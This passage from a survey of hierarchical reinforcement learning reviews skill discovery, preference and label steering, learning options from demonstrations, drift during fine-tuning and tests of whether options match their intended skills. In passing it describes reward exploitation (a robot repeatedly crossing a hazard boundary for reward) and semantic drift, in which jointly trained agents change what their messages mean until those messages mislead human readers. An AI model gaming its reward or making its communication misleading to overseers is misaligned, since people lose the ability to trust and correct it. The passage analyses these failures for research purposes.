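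A person watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. A reward function learns to predict these choices. MaestroMotif also learns a reward function this way, but from a language model's choices. The total reward is the distance reward plus α times the preference reward. With α = 0 the method is plain LSD, and a larger α gives better-behaved but less varied skills.

The main test used a circular room with four hazardous areas. The preferred behaviour was to travel as far as possible from the start while avoiding the hazards. After training, a second controller used the skills to reach random goals. It received a reward only at the goal and no information about the hazards. SMERL, included in the table, is an older approach that puts good behaviour first and adds variety afterwards.

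| Skills from | Goals reached | Cost from hazards |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| LSD, no preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| LSD with preferences | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Adding preferences to LSD cut the cost by 44% and reduced the share of goals reached by one percentage point. The controller had no information about the hazards, so the caution, though incomplete, must have come from the skills. SMERL with preferences had a lower cost but reached far fewer goals. Hussonnois and colleagues suggest this may be because its skills covered less of the room.

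A programmed rule, rather than a person, supplied most of these preferences. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were about as poorly aligned as LSD's. The researchers also spent an hour making 1,400 comparisons themselves, then trained a model on them to stand in for human judgement. Results with this model were similar but noisier. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) extends the approach to many people and aims to preserve the criteria they share when their tastes differ.

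### Steering with names

Preferences rank behaviours on a single scale, which is awkward if the designer wants several kinds of skill. Someone who prefers running to kicking does not necessarily want an agent that only runs. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) instead has the person watch one segment and label it with a type of behaviour, such as "running", or mark it "irrelevant".

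A predictor learns these labels. The algorithm then divides the skills equally among the named types, so that they can't all become the easiest type, and rewards each skill with the logarithm of the predictor's probability for its assigned type. A skill assigned to "running" gets −0.22 for a step where the predictor gives "running" a probability of 0.8, and −2.30 where the probability is 0.1. The algorithm also adds rewards for variety and exploration, which encourage different ways of running.

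The formula closely resembles DIAYN's, but the labels come from a person. In DIAYN, label 3 means whatever skill 3 does, and the classifier adapts as the skill changes. In this method, the skill labelled "running" has to match what a person called running. Of the methods for steering discovery, this one comes closest to specifying intended skills, although the person can only name behaviour that has already appeared in some form.

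When the algorithm picked segments at random for labelling, only 15% of those from a four-legged robot and 2% of those from a hopping robot showed any of the wanted behaviours. The method therefore uses its own predictor to pick promising segments, which raised the share above 50% for every robot tested. The low figures also suggest that undirected variety rarely produces what a designer wants.

The clearest comparison between the labelling method and the preference method used a round room, where the wanted behaviours were trips to particular sectors. The number of sectors ranged from two to 16. The preference method began to miss sectors once there were four, while the labelling method covered them more evenly. On simulated robots, the labelling method also tended to do better than the other methods after further training on a task. Without that training, its lead over the preference method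 was less certain.

Most of the labels again came from a program. In one test, the researchers made 400 labels by hand in about 20 minutes, and the resulting skills looked similar to those from simulated labels. But the human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time. Some disagreements were over paths that ended just outside a target sector, which a person may accept but a strict rule won't. An operator who relies on the name "go to sector 4" would want to know which standard the skill follows.

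### Steering with videos and model scores

DoDont, the method in *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), takes even less of a person's time, needing about eight short videos, four of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. It trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart and multiplies METRA's distance reward by the classifier's output, which is between 0 and 1. A distance reward of 0.6 stays at 0.6 if the step looks like the wanted videos and drops to nearly 0 if it looks like the unwanted ones.

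Kim and colleagues used videos of running as the wanted behaviour and videos of random movement as the unwanted one. A four-legged robot learned to run upright, whereas METRA alone mostly made it roll. The robot learned to run in all directions, although the videos showed only a few, so it was not just copying them. Without the unwanted videos, the method failed to capture the behaviour properly. Adding the classifier's output to the reward worked less well than multiplying the reward by it, at least for the weights they tried.

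Yang and colleagues replace the videos with a written description and a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on text or images. If the robot's state is a list of numbers, ChatGPT or Claude writes a short scoring function from the description. The function for the cheetah checks the body's angle and counts anything beyond 90 degrees as a flip. If the agent receives only images, the model CLIP compares each image with two phrases, "agent stands normally" and "agent flips over". The score is 1 for wanted states and 0 for unwanted ones, and it again multiplies the METRA reward.

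On the cheetah that saw only images, this method, FoG, flipped least of all the methods that learned to move around. METRA flipped in more than 70% of episodes and DoDont in more than 35%, though all three covered similar amounts of ground. The DoDont figure looks worse than Kim and colleagues' own report that it learned to run without rolling or flipping. Yang and colleagues traced the flipping to DoDont's classifier, which had used an unintended cue, the colour of the ground, to tell the eight videos apart. The colour changed with the robot's position, so the classifier gave flips high scores when the robot reached unfamiliar ground.

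The ranking was different when the goal was to keep robots out of hazardous areas. Both studies included a version of METRA with a handwritten score of 1 in safe areas and 0 in hazardous ones, and it did best in both. Yang and colleagues' method produced only a strong preference for the safe side. When a rule is easy to code, writing it by hand is probably better than using a foundation model. Foundation models are more useful for descriptions that are hard to turn into code. For example, Yang and colleagues report that a humanoid robot learned to be "twisted" and "stretched". Each of their results comes from three training runs.

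A score of 0 also removes rewards without adding penalties. Suppose a skill's direction leads away from a hazard, and each step in that direction gives a reward of 0.6. A step back normally gives −0.6, so pacing back and forth gives a total of zero. If the score is 0 inside the hazard, stepping back into it gives 0, and stepping out again gives 0.6 every time. A robot with room to keep walking through safe ground gets more reward by doing so, but one that has reached a wall could collect reward by crossing the hazard's boundary repeatedly. This case is hypothetical, but it resembles the robot that keeps opening and shutting a door.

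Even when the scores work, they only remove some unwanted behaviours from the set. If a cheetah never flips, its skills still correspond to directions in a learned space, and someone has to watch a skill to find out where it takes the cheetah.

Rho and colleagues use language to decide which differences between states count. A language model describes each state according to a person's prompt, and the distance between two states is the difference in meaning between their descriptions. One prompt had the model describe the distance between a robot arm and an object until the arm touched the object, and then how far the object had moved. After contact, waving the arm no longer changed the description, so it earned no reward, and the arm learned to push the object as far as it could. With another prompt, the robot learned to handle only the edible ones among four objects on a table.

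### Subgoals that ignore most of the state

A prompt like that requires a person to know which features matter. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) try to let the agent work this out. They criticise existing discovery methods for what they call state-reaching, where a skill aims to recreate an entire state. A robot that once grabbed a cup from a cluttered table would then also have to restore the position of every other object. With five other objects and ten possible positions for each, "holding the cup" splits into 100,000 separate goals.

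Their algorithm builds subgoals from surprises. A novelty estimate is high for states unlike those the agent has seen before, and falls roughly with the square root of the number of visits, from 0.5 after four visits to 0.1 after a hundred. Each new option comes about as follows:

1. The agent runs an existing option to its subgoal and explores from there, looking for novel states as well as task reward.
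2. If novelty rises well above its usual level, the algorithm takes the most novel state and compares it with dull states from the same stretch of experience.
3. It divides the image into candidate features, such as objects, and estimates how much each one contributed to the jump in novelty.
4. It builds a classifier that checks only the features that mattered. The new option earns a reward of 1 and stops when the classifier finds a match.

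In the simpler version of step 3, the algorithm resets one feature at a time to its dull value. Suppose an agent has just opened a door for the first time and the novelty is 0.9. Shutting the door in the image lowers the novelty to 0.2, so the door matters. Moving a ball back to its old place lowers the novelty only to 0.88, a drop smaller than the threshold of 0.1, so the classifier ignores the ball.

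Bagaria and colleagues tested this in three image-based worlds where rewards are rare. In MiniGrid's KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. In Visual Taxi, it has to fetch a passenger and deliver them to one of eight places. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with many rooms, keys and enemies. They compared their agent with three others. Two had no options, and one of these sought novelty. The third discovered subgoals in the same way as their agent but required the whole image to match. Averaged over five runs, their agent had the best final performance in all three worlds. The whole-image agent beat the novelty-seeking agent in KeyCorridor but did worse than it in the other two.

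An agent that rarely reaches its subgoals explores less and finds fewer new ones, so the whole-image agent could have done worse for that reason alone. Bagaria and colleagues therefore gave both agents the same fixed set of novel states in Montezuma's Revenge and let each build its own classifiers for them. The agent with selected features finished with a return of about 1,100, and the whole-image agent finished with 0.

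This is good evidence that ignoring irrelevant features makes subgoals easier to learn. The size of the gap is less informative, because the whole-image test required an almost exact match of every pixel and used settings chosen for the other method. A looser test of similarity between states might have done better.

The options are unusually easy to inspect because each has boxes around the parts of the image that it checks. One option in KeyCorridor amounts to "enter the locked room with the ball", wherever the key is and whether or not the door is open, which a designer could well have asked for. Others are odder. In Montezuma's Revenge, one option's goal is to pick up a key with exactly one life left, presumably because the agent had one life left when it first picked up the key. Another checks only that the player is in a certain part of the screen, and it fires in several different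 rooms. Some options depend on moving enemies that the agent can't control.

The number of options in that game levelled off at around 200. An operator could look through 200 sets of boxes and discard the strange ones, which isn't possible with most discovered options. But the boxes only show where an option is supposed to stop, not how the agent gets there.

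## Fixing skills with demonstrations, labels and language

A designer who can't write a reward for a skill may still be able to demonstrate it. People can steer a robot arm by hand, play a game or program a controller, and record the states and actions. Labels on the recording then restrict how the options can divide the work. In the cup task, the options can divide the four steps in 16 ways if there are no labels. A label on each step leaves only one. The names "pick up, deliver" without any timing leave three, because the switch can come after the first, second or third step.

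### A label for every step

The usual way to learn from recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded actions by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded steps. If every step has a label, the algorithm cuts each recording wherever the label changes and trains each option only on the pieces with its label. The cuts also show where each option should stop.

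*TACO* (Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2018) uses this fully labelled method as a reference point, but calls it labour-intensive because someone has to segment every recording by hand. Even with better labels, a cloned policy can make a small error that takes the agent to a state the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make another. Shiarlis and colleagues reduce this problem by adding noise during recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes.

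### Only the names, in order

Writing down which skills occur in a recording, and in what order, takes much less work than marking every boundary. The algorithm then has to find the boundaries. Suppose a robot makes this six-step recording, with the label "get key, open door":

right, right, pick up, up, up, unlock

If each skill lasts at least one step, the boundary can come after any of the first five steps. A recording with 200 steps and four skills, roughly the size of one of the robot-arm tasks in *TACO*, can be divided in about 1.3 million ways.

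A second recording starts in the same place and has the label "get key, open chest":

right, right, pick up, down, down, unlock

The two recordings pass through the same states until the robot holds the key. The robot then moves up in one recording and down in the other. If "get key" includes the fourth step in both recordings, it has to move the robot both up and down from the same state. If it includes the fourth step in only one, it has to both continue and stop in that state. Neither is possible for a skill that does one definite thing in each state, so the second recording rules out the boundaries after steps 4 and 5.

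A policy that randomly goes up half the time and down half the time could still explain the late boundaries, but it would make the two recordings together at most a quarter as likely as they are with the boundary after the third step.

Three boundaries are still possible. For example, "get key" could be a single step to the right, with "open door" and "open chest" each including the steps to fetch the key. A recording labeled only "get key" that begins at the same start and ends when the robot picks up the key would show which boundary is correct.

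TACO considers all the boundaries at once and learns the options at the same time. Let fₜ(k) be the probability of the recorded actions up to step t with the k-th named skill running at that step. With πₖ for that skill's policy and βₖ for its probability of stopping,

fₜ(k) = πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) [fₜ₋₁(k) (1 − βₖ(sₜ)) + fₜ₋₁(k−1) βₖ₋₁(sₜ)]

As in the recursion for responsibilities, the skill was either already running or has just taken over, but here it can only take over from the skill named before it. Suppose that after three steps these probabilities are 0.06 for "get key" and 0.02 for "open door". In the next state, "get key" stops with probability 0.7. If it continues, it goes up with probability 0.1, while "open door" goes up with probability 0.8. After the robot moves up, the values are 0.1 × 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.0018 for "get key" and 0.8 × (0.02 + 0.06 × 0.7) = 0.0496 for "open door". On the evidence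 so far, "open door" has about 96% of the responsibility for the step.

Shiarlis and colleagues point out that the fixed order of the names prevents two kinds of option collapse. An algorithm that must account for every name in sequence can't switch constantly between two options or assign the whole recording to one.

The TACO paper compares TACO with a two-stage method that first finds the single most likely set of boundaries between skills and then clones each skill. The table gives the percentage of steps that received the correct skill name.

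| Method | Visiting places on a plane | Crafting game | Robot arm with a keypad, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 95.3 | 95.6 | 99.0 |
| Two-stage, simple network | 89.0 | 41.4 | 84.6 |
| Two-stage, recurrent network | 80.0 | 57.1 | 48.8 |

Small boundary errors can ruin the cloned policies. In a version of the keypad task where the arm observed its joint angles and distances to the keys, the two-stage methods labelled at least 90% of the steps correctly but never completed a test sequence. The states just before and just after a switch look alike but require different actions. If an option is trained on one step that moves up at speed 1 and another that moves down at speed 1 from nearly the same state, standing still minimizes the squared error.

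With enough recordings, TACO came close to the fully labelled method on most tasks. It outperformed that method on the joint-angle keypad task when trained on 1,000 or more recordings. Shiarlis and colleagues attribute this to training over many possible boundaries, which exposes each option to more data. Training can still converge too early on one set of boundaries, so they randomly switch off parts of the network during training to vary which boundaries get the most weight.

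### Sketches without recordings

Names can constrain options without demonstrations. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) gives an agent several tasks and a "policy sketch" for each, an ordered list of named subtasks. In the paper's crafting game, for example, the sketch for making a plank is "get wood, use toolshed", and the one for making a stick is "get wood, use workbench". The names are arbitrary symbols to the agent, and the task reward is its only feedback.

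Each name has its own option, which runs until it picks a special stop action. The next option in the sketch then starts. The agent uses the same "get wood" option in every task whose sketch contains that name, and trains it on experience from all those tasks. Each task has its own critic, because the same behaviour can be worth different amounts in different tasks.

Sharing options across tasks gives their names meaning. "Get wood" can't include the walk to the toolshed, because the stick task also uses "get wood" but then needs the workbench. "Use toolshed" can't easily include collecting materials either. The sketch for making a rope is "get grass, use toolshed", so if the agent started the second option with nothing, there would be no way to tell within that option whether to collect wood or grass. In the key example, early boundaries survived because no such task ruled them out.

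Training starts with short sketches and moves on to longer ones once the average reward on every current task passes a threshold. Within each stage, the agent practises more often on the tasks it does worst on. Andreas and colleagues then tested the finished options on two held-out tasks, each with four subtasks. The table shows how often agents completed tasks in the crafting game.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks with a sketch | New tasks without a sketch |
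|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sketches | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| One policy with the sketch as an input | 49% | 1% | – |
| A separate policy for each task | 44% | – | 1% |
| Option-critic | 47% | – | 42% |

The agent received no further training on the new tasks when it had a sketch, but had to learn which options to choose when it didn't. Option-critic never received the sketches, so its lower scores are partly due to its having less information. The policy with the sketch as an input is a fairer comparison. It had the same names in the same order but did much worse, which suggests that reusing a separate option for each name matters more than having the names.

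Andreas and colleagues take success on new sketches as a sign that the options learned what their names suggest. That is reasonable, since an option that did something else would probably fail in an unfamiliar sequence, but the success directly shows only that the tasks were completed. A sketch can also lower performance. In their maze tasks, the sketch always described a route to the goal, but shorter routes sometimes existed.

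### Instructions in ordinary language

A symbol such as "get wood" has no connection to "get iron" unless the algorithm learns one. Sentences share words, so a model that already knows the language can use what it learned from one instruction to interpret another. *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (2021) starts from a pretrained language model and a set of demonstrations, only some of which come with written descriptions of their subtasks. It then repeats three steps:

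1. It finds the stretch of actions that best matches each description.
2. It infers descriptions for the demonstrations that have none.
3. It retrains the policy on all the segments and descriptions.

A few annotated demonstrations can thus supply names for many others. However, a mistaken description in one round can become training data for the next. If the model describes a walk past the door as "open the door", the retrained policy will be a little more likely to produce and accept that description again. The annotated demonstrations limit this because they stay in the training data every round.

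A description also doesn't specify how finely to divide the task. "Bring the cup to the table" covers all four stages of the cup task, so an algorithm given only this sentence has no more information about where picking up ends and delivering begins than one given no labels.

### Skills from unlabelled recordings

Without labels, an algorithm has to rely on regularities in the recordings. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, use only the observations at first, so the method can learn from video that doesn't include the player's actions. The designer supplies the maximum number of skills. The method, called HiSD, then works as follows:

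1. It assigns each frame to the skill whose typical frames it most resembles. Penalties discourage it from giving nearby frames different skills and from using the skills in very uneven proportions.
2. It reduces each recording to a sequence of skills and looks for repeated pairs. If "wood, table, pickaxe" and "wood, table, sword" both occur, it makes "wood, table" a larger skill. Repeating this produces a grammar, a set of rules for building long sequences from shorter ones.
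3. It clones each basic skill into an option, which requires recordings with actions. It also trains classifiers for where the option may start and stop. Larger skills run their parts in order.

Harvey and colleagues tested the segments in Craftax and in the full version of Minecraft. The Craftax recordings came from a planner, and the Minecraft recordings came from a trained agent that wandered and made redundant moves. The table shows the average overlap between discovered and reference segments, as a percentage of the steps that either covers. OMPN and CompILE are older methods.

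| Task | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: collect wood and stone | 63 | 75 | 76 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66 | 30 | 45 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, varied order | 59 | 27 | 32 |
| Craftax: six kinds of goal | 62 | 49 | 56 |
| Minecraft: 14 broad skills | 38 | 14 | 6 |
| Minecraft: 44 specific skills | 31 | 14 | 6 |

HiSD did best in every task except the simplest, even though the other two methods also received the actions and the correct order of the skills. Results varied considerably between runs, so HiSD's small lead with six kinds of goal is uncertain. For scale, if a skill lasts ten steps and the discovered segment contains eight of them plus two others, the overlap is 8/12, or 67%. Most of the Craftax results are slightly worse than that, and the Minecraft results are much worse.

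The reference segments come from a program that tracks the inventory and logs what the player interacts with. They reflect one sensible way to divide the game. Someone who treated walking to a tree and chopping it down as separate skills would draw different boundaries and get different scores.

Errors in the segments also carry over to the grammar. When the stone-pickaxe recordings all had the skills in the same order, the correct labels produced one hierarchy for all 500 recordings, but HiSD found 36. In Minecraft, it found a different hierarchy for every recording. The grammar treats "wood, table" and "wood, stone, table" as unrelated sequences even if the extra "stone" is just a few mislabelled frames.

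The options were still useful. In Craftax, an agent using HiSD's hierarchy learned to make a wooden pickaxe almost perfectly within about 30,000 steps, while PPO with single actions failed. Cloning the options required about 250 recordings that included actions to reach 94% of the maximum reward. In Minecraft, the agent learned to collect a log half the time, while agents with options cloned from the reference labels did so every time, so the imperfect segments substantially reduced performance there.

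### Switches inside a sequence model

A more recent approach is to look for skills inside a network that has already learned to imitate. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. The recordings showed a grid-world agent or a simulated four-legged robot visiting coloured places in various orders, but didn't include the order as a label.

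Kobayashi and colleagues then froze this model and added a controller that changes its internal activity. The controller holds a code z and a switch β between 0 and 1. At each step the code becomes

new z = β × (proposed code) + (1 − β) × (old z)

If β is 0, the model keeps the old code and continues the same behaviour, and if β is 1, a new code replaces it. During training, the controller receives the whole recording and learns codes that help the model predict the actions. A penalty limits how much information the codes can carry, which favours few switches.

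The switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call this division "essentially perfect" and show three example recordings from each environment. Such a close match is impressive for a robot with eight joints, but a few recordings are weaker evidence than a score over many. The tasks are also simpler than Minecraft, with experts who head fairly directly from one coloured place to the next.

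The switches matched the subgoals only when the model was frozen. When the researchers trained the model and the controller together, for most strengths of the penalty the controller switched once at the beginning and then kept the same code. This is the same failure as one option running for the whole episode, even though the training signal was imitation instead of the task reward.

Finding the right moment to switch was also easier than finding a code that works as a command. The researchers took codes that had been active when the robot reached a given colour and inserted them in new situations. Inserting a colour's code 30 steps into an episode raised the robot's success at reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurred in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes had some of the intended effect, but the robot still usually failed to reach the colour.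 The codes were noisy samples from other layouts, so selecting them more carefully might work better.

Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained one controller for each true subgoal, and activating these controllers in the right order solved new, longer tasks at a high rate. Reinforcement learning over the unlabelled codes still solved long tasks with a single reward at the end, while the same model trained action by action failed. Before reinforcement learning, random sampling of actions would have succeeded about once in a million attempts.

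### The wrong behaviour under the right name

Even perfect boundaries between skills don't determine which skill an option learns. Suppose the key lies under a lamp in every recording. A cloned "get key" option can learn to walk to the lamp and still match every labelled step. If someone then moves the key, the "get key" option will still go to the lamp.

If the digits in Shiarlis and colleagues' keypad task had always been in the same places, the robot could have learned to press each one from its joint angles alone, without using the observed positions of the digits. "Press 5" would then have meant "move the arm to this position". To prevent this, they swapped the digits around in every recording and tested the robot on a layout it had never seen. In the version with images, they removed the joint angles but kept the digits in place, so the training data for that version fit "press the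 key marked 5" and "press the key in the middle" equally well.

The same thing can happen to skills that always follow one another. In the grid world of Kobayashi and colleagues, the experts always visited the colours in fixed pairs, going from colour 0 to colour 1, from colour 2 to colour 3, and so on. The researchers define each pair as one subgoal, and the switches matched these pairs. To get a separate "go to colour 0" skill, a designer would have needed recordings in which the agent went from colour 0 to different places, like the second recording in the key example.

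More recordings help only if they separate features that appeared together in the earlier ones. A thousand recordings with the key under the lamp are as ambiguous as one, but adding a single recording with the key elsewhere could remove the ambiguity.

### Drift when training continues

A designer may clone the right skills and then train them further on the task reward because the demonstrations were imperfect or the task has changed. In the cup task, that reward does not favor keeping each option's original skill, because all 16 divisions earn the same return.

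*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that pretrained skills can change quickly during such training. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to do four tasks in sequence: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The policy could already do the last two but not the first two. While it was learning the first two, it seldom reached the later ones, and updates to its shared network rapidly overwrote those skills. It had to relearn them and ended up doing hardly better than a policy trained from scratch. Across the paper's analyses, relearned policies differed significantly from the originals.

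In NetHack, they started from a policy cloned from a program that plays the game. The program sometimes solves the puzzles in the Sokoban branch, which give no immediate reward. Further training on the game's reward made the policy worse at these puzzles, because other behaviour earned reward sooner. This is the closest evidence on cloned options. But both experiments used a single policy instead of separate options, so the amount of drift could differ in an agent with its own network for each option.

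One remedy keeps the cloning objective during later training. The algorithm stores states from the original training and penalises the new policy for departing from the old one in those states. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the old policy went left with probability 0.9 and right otherwise, the penalty is 0 for a new policy that does the same, 0.37 for one that goes each way half the time, and 1.76 for one that goes left with probability 0.1. With this penalty, the robot arm completed all four jobs 80% of the time. In NetHack, the best version of the penalty raised the score from about 5,000 for the original policy to over 10,000.

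The best states in which to compare the two policies depend on the task. In NetHack, comparing them in the states that the agent currently visits worked best. The same method failed completely with the robot arm, because it also forced the new policy to copy the old one during the first two jobs, which the old policy couldn't do. Wołczyk and colleagues recommend trying both choices of states.

*Skill-Critic* (2023) applies a similar penalty to a hierarchy. It learns skills from data, then trains both the high-level policy and the skills on the task, with a penalty that keeps each close to its pretrained version. The high-level policy trains alone for a while before the skills start to change.

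*SkillS* (2022) argues that fine-tuning often fails because networks don't easily move away from what they have already learned, and cites findings that a penalty for leaving old skills can be too restrictive. This is compatible with the concern that fine-tuning changes skills too much. A policy could keep its old behaviour in states where it needs new behaviour, while forgetting useful behaviour in states it has stopped visiting.

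Drift can also affect what names mean. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) studied a strategy game in which an instructor policy sends messages, such as "build" followed by the name of a unit, and an executor policy acts on them. If the two train together, they can change the meaning of the words without losing reward. For example, the instructor could start sending the message for archers whenever cavalry is needed, and the executor could learn to respond with cavalry. The messages would then mislead a person reading them.

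The study measured this by adding up the probability, for each message, that the executor trained a different unit from the one named. The total was 2.98 after joint training and 1.98 when the policies trained on several tasks, so the mismatch fell by about a third but remained considerable. The study also proves that training on several tasks can eliminate the drift in a simple signalling game.

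Freezing a cloned option prevents drift but also preserves its mistakes. If the "get key" option learned to walk to the lamp, further training of the high-level policy can make the agent use that option less, but can't make the option find the key.

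## Testing whether an option is the intended skill

To find out whether an option is the intended skill, a researcher has to test that option itself, because the agent's return also depends on its other options, the high-level policy that chooses among them and the task. As the cup task showed, an agent can earn a high return with options that match no intended skill, or a low return with perfect options if its high-level policy chooses badly among them.

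### Where the gains from hierarchy come from

Even a large improvement from adding a hierarchy is weak evidence that the agent has learned skills. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress. One common explanation was that agents learn more easily with meaningful behaviours, such as walking to a given spot, than with individual joint movements.

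To test this, they trained a "shadow" agent that had no hierarchy but took 30% of its training data from a hierarchical agent's experience. When its updates summed rewards over several steps, the shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical one in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth. The hierarchy therefore helped mainly by collecting good experience.

They also trained five ordinary agents on the full task reward and picked one at random every few steps to control the robot. There was no high-level policy, and none of the five agents had a separate role. Together they matched the hierarchical agents in every task except the one where the robot had to push a block out of its way. Someone who saw only their success rate could easily have concluded that they had learned five useful skills.

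Nachum and colleagues did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks, and their hierarchies switched behaviour at fixed intervals. A later paper, *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, also attributed its gains to exploration.

### Success from many starting states

The most direct test is to run the option by itself and see whether it does its job:

1. Before watching the option, the tester writes down where the skill should work, what counts as success and which side effects count as failure.
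2. The tester places the agent in many of those starting states, including some that it rarely visits.
3. The agent runs only this option until the option stops or a time limit expires.
4. The tester records whether it succeeded, and where and when it stopped.

This gives a success rate for each group of starting states. An average over all of them can mislead. Suppose an option succeeds from 95% of the states where the high-level policy usually starts it but from only 40% of the others. If 90% of test runs begin in the usual states, the average is 89.5%, but an operator who starts the option by hand from an unusual state needs to know the 40% figure. The number of runs also matters, because an option that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 runs in a row.

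*Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023) used part of this procedure. It compared which buttons the learned options reached from 1,000 random starting states, each in a random maze. The options reached clearly different buttons, whereas a single policy trained without options reached all the buttons about equally often. The options therefore behaved differently, but the researchers had not named a skill that each should match. One option tended to move upwards, but the researchers found the options otherwise hard to interpret.

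Emunds and colleagues did have named skills, and their method, NEXUS, gives each one its own reward, usually written by a language model from the game's manual. In the submarine game Seaquest, agents trained only on the score mostly shot enemies, while NEXUS agents progressed more evenly across all the named skills. In Kangaroo, NEXUS agents reliably learned to climb and collect fruit, while the comparison agents mostly dealt with threats. One of the comparison agents had a hierarchy without separate skill rewards, so hierarchy alone probably doesn't explain the difference. These results appear to describe each agent's overall achievements, so they don't show where an individual skill can start and still succeed.

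A tester may also want to know which conditions a skill needs. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, automated the search for these conditions for whole agents. Their algorithm starts with terms users understand, such as "has the key" or "next to the monster". It generates descriptions of a capability that differ in one condition, then tests them by asking the agent to get from one state to another, choosing the states so that the descriptions predict different results. If the agent can defeat a living monster, for example, the algorithm discards the description that requires the monster to be dead already.

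The same procedure could work for an option if the tester started it in those states. But Verma and colleagues assume that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the agent can observe everything relevant. Their vocabulary also had no term for the direction the player was facing, although some actions work only when the player faces the right way. A description can therefore omit a condition that the user's vocabulary has no word for.

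The main blind spot of the success test is its definition of success, which can have the same loopholes as an option reward.

### Agreement with labelled skills

Another test compares the options an agent uses with the skills that a person would say it is performing. The tester records the agent at work, and someone who can't see which option is running labels each step with a skill. The tester then counts how often each option and each skill occur together. For example, a recording of 100 steps with two options and two skills might give these counts:

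| | Steps of skill A | Steps of skill B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Option 2 | 15 | 35 | 50 |

An option's index is arbitrary, so the score uses the matching that gives agreement on the most steps. Matching option 1 with A and option 2 with B gives agreement on 45 + 35 = 80 steps, while the reverse matching gives 15 + 5 = 20. The agreement score is therefore 80%.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because each step counts towards exactly one of the two matchings, so their scores add up to 100% and the better one is at least 50%. In this recording, an agent that used option 1 for every step would score 60%, because skill A takes up 60 of the 100 steps.

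Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement score for chance. If each option ran half the time regardless of the skill, the options would match the labels on about 50% of the steps. An observed agreement of 80% therefore gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. For the agent that uses only option 1, the observed and expected agreement are both 60%, so kappa is 0.

The rules for matching matter even more when there are many options. Suppose an agent has 100 options and runs each for one step in random order. If the tester may assign any number of options to the same skill, each option is matched to the skill that was happening on its single step, and the agent scores 100% even though none of its options is a real skill. If each skill can have only one option, the same agent scores 2%. To allow several options per skill, a tester can assign them using one set of recordings and calculate the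 score on another.

The individual counts also show that option 1's label is more reliable than option 2's, which the overall score hides. The agent is performing skill A 90% of the time when option 1 is running, but skill B only 70% of the time when option 2 is running. The 20 mismatched steps could be slightly late switches, which may be harmless, or one long run of the wrong skill. The test covers only the recorded steps, so an option can match its label on all of them and still fail in a state where the agent never used it.

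The labels depend on how people divide up a task. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the result much worse. They studied 806 people on 30 planning tasks. If they are right, labellers may agree when one division clearly makes planning easier, and disagree when several are about equally convenient. In the second case, a low score might reflect a reasonable division that the labeller didn't choose. The segment scores for Craftax and Minecraft recordings have the same limitation.

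### Removing and replacing options

A tester can also intervene in a trained agent by forbidding an option, so that the high-level policy chooses among the rest, or by replacing it with a different one, such as a hand-written version of the intended skill. The tester does not train the agent further, because the remaining options could otherwise learn to do the missing one's job.

The cup task shows what these tests can reveal. In this task, option A should reach and grasp, while option B should carry and let go. The table assumes that the high-level policy switches options at the same points as before and that, in every row except the last, options take wrong actions in the stages they are not responsible for.

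| How the options divide the work | Without A, the robot fails at | Without B, the robot fails at | With a hand-written "pick up the cup" in place of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks up, B delivers (intended) | Reaching | Carrying | Succeeds |
| A reaches and carries, B grasps and lets go | Reaching | Grasping | Fails at carrying |
| A does everything | Reaching | Never | Fails at carrying |
| A and B can both do everything | Never | Never | Depends on when A runs |

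Forbidding A reduces the return to zero in the first three cases, so the return alone doesn't show what A does. The tester also has to record where the robot fails. Replacing A with the hand-written skill is more informative here, because the replacement works only if the high-level policy was using A to pick up the cup.

Removal can miss a correct skill when options overlap. A perfect "pick up the cup" option appears unnecessary if another option can do the same thing. Removal can also make an option seem to match its label when it doesn't. If a robot can no longer reach the kitchen after losing its "go to the kitchen" option, the cause could be that the option opened a door along the way. Replacement is harder to misread, but it requires a working version of the skill, which the designer often hoped to avoid writing.

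In a similar intervention, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted the code for a colour partway through an episode, which made the robot somewhat more likely to go to that colour.

### Reuse in a new task

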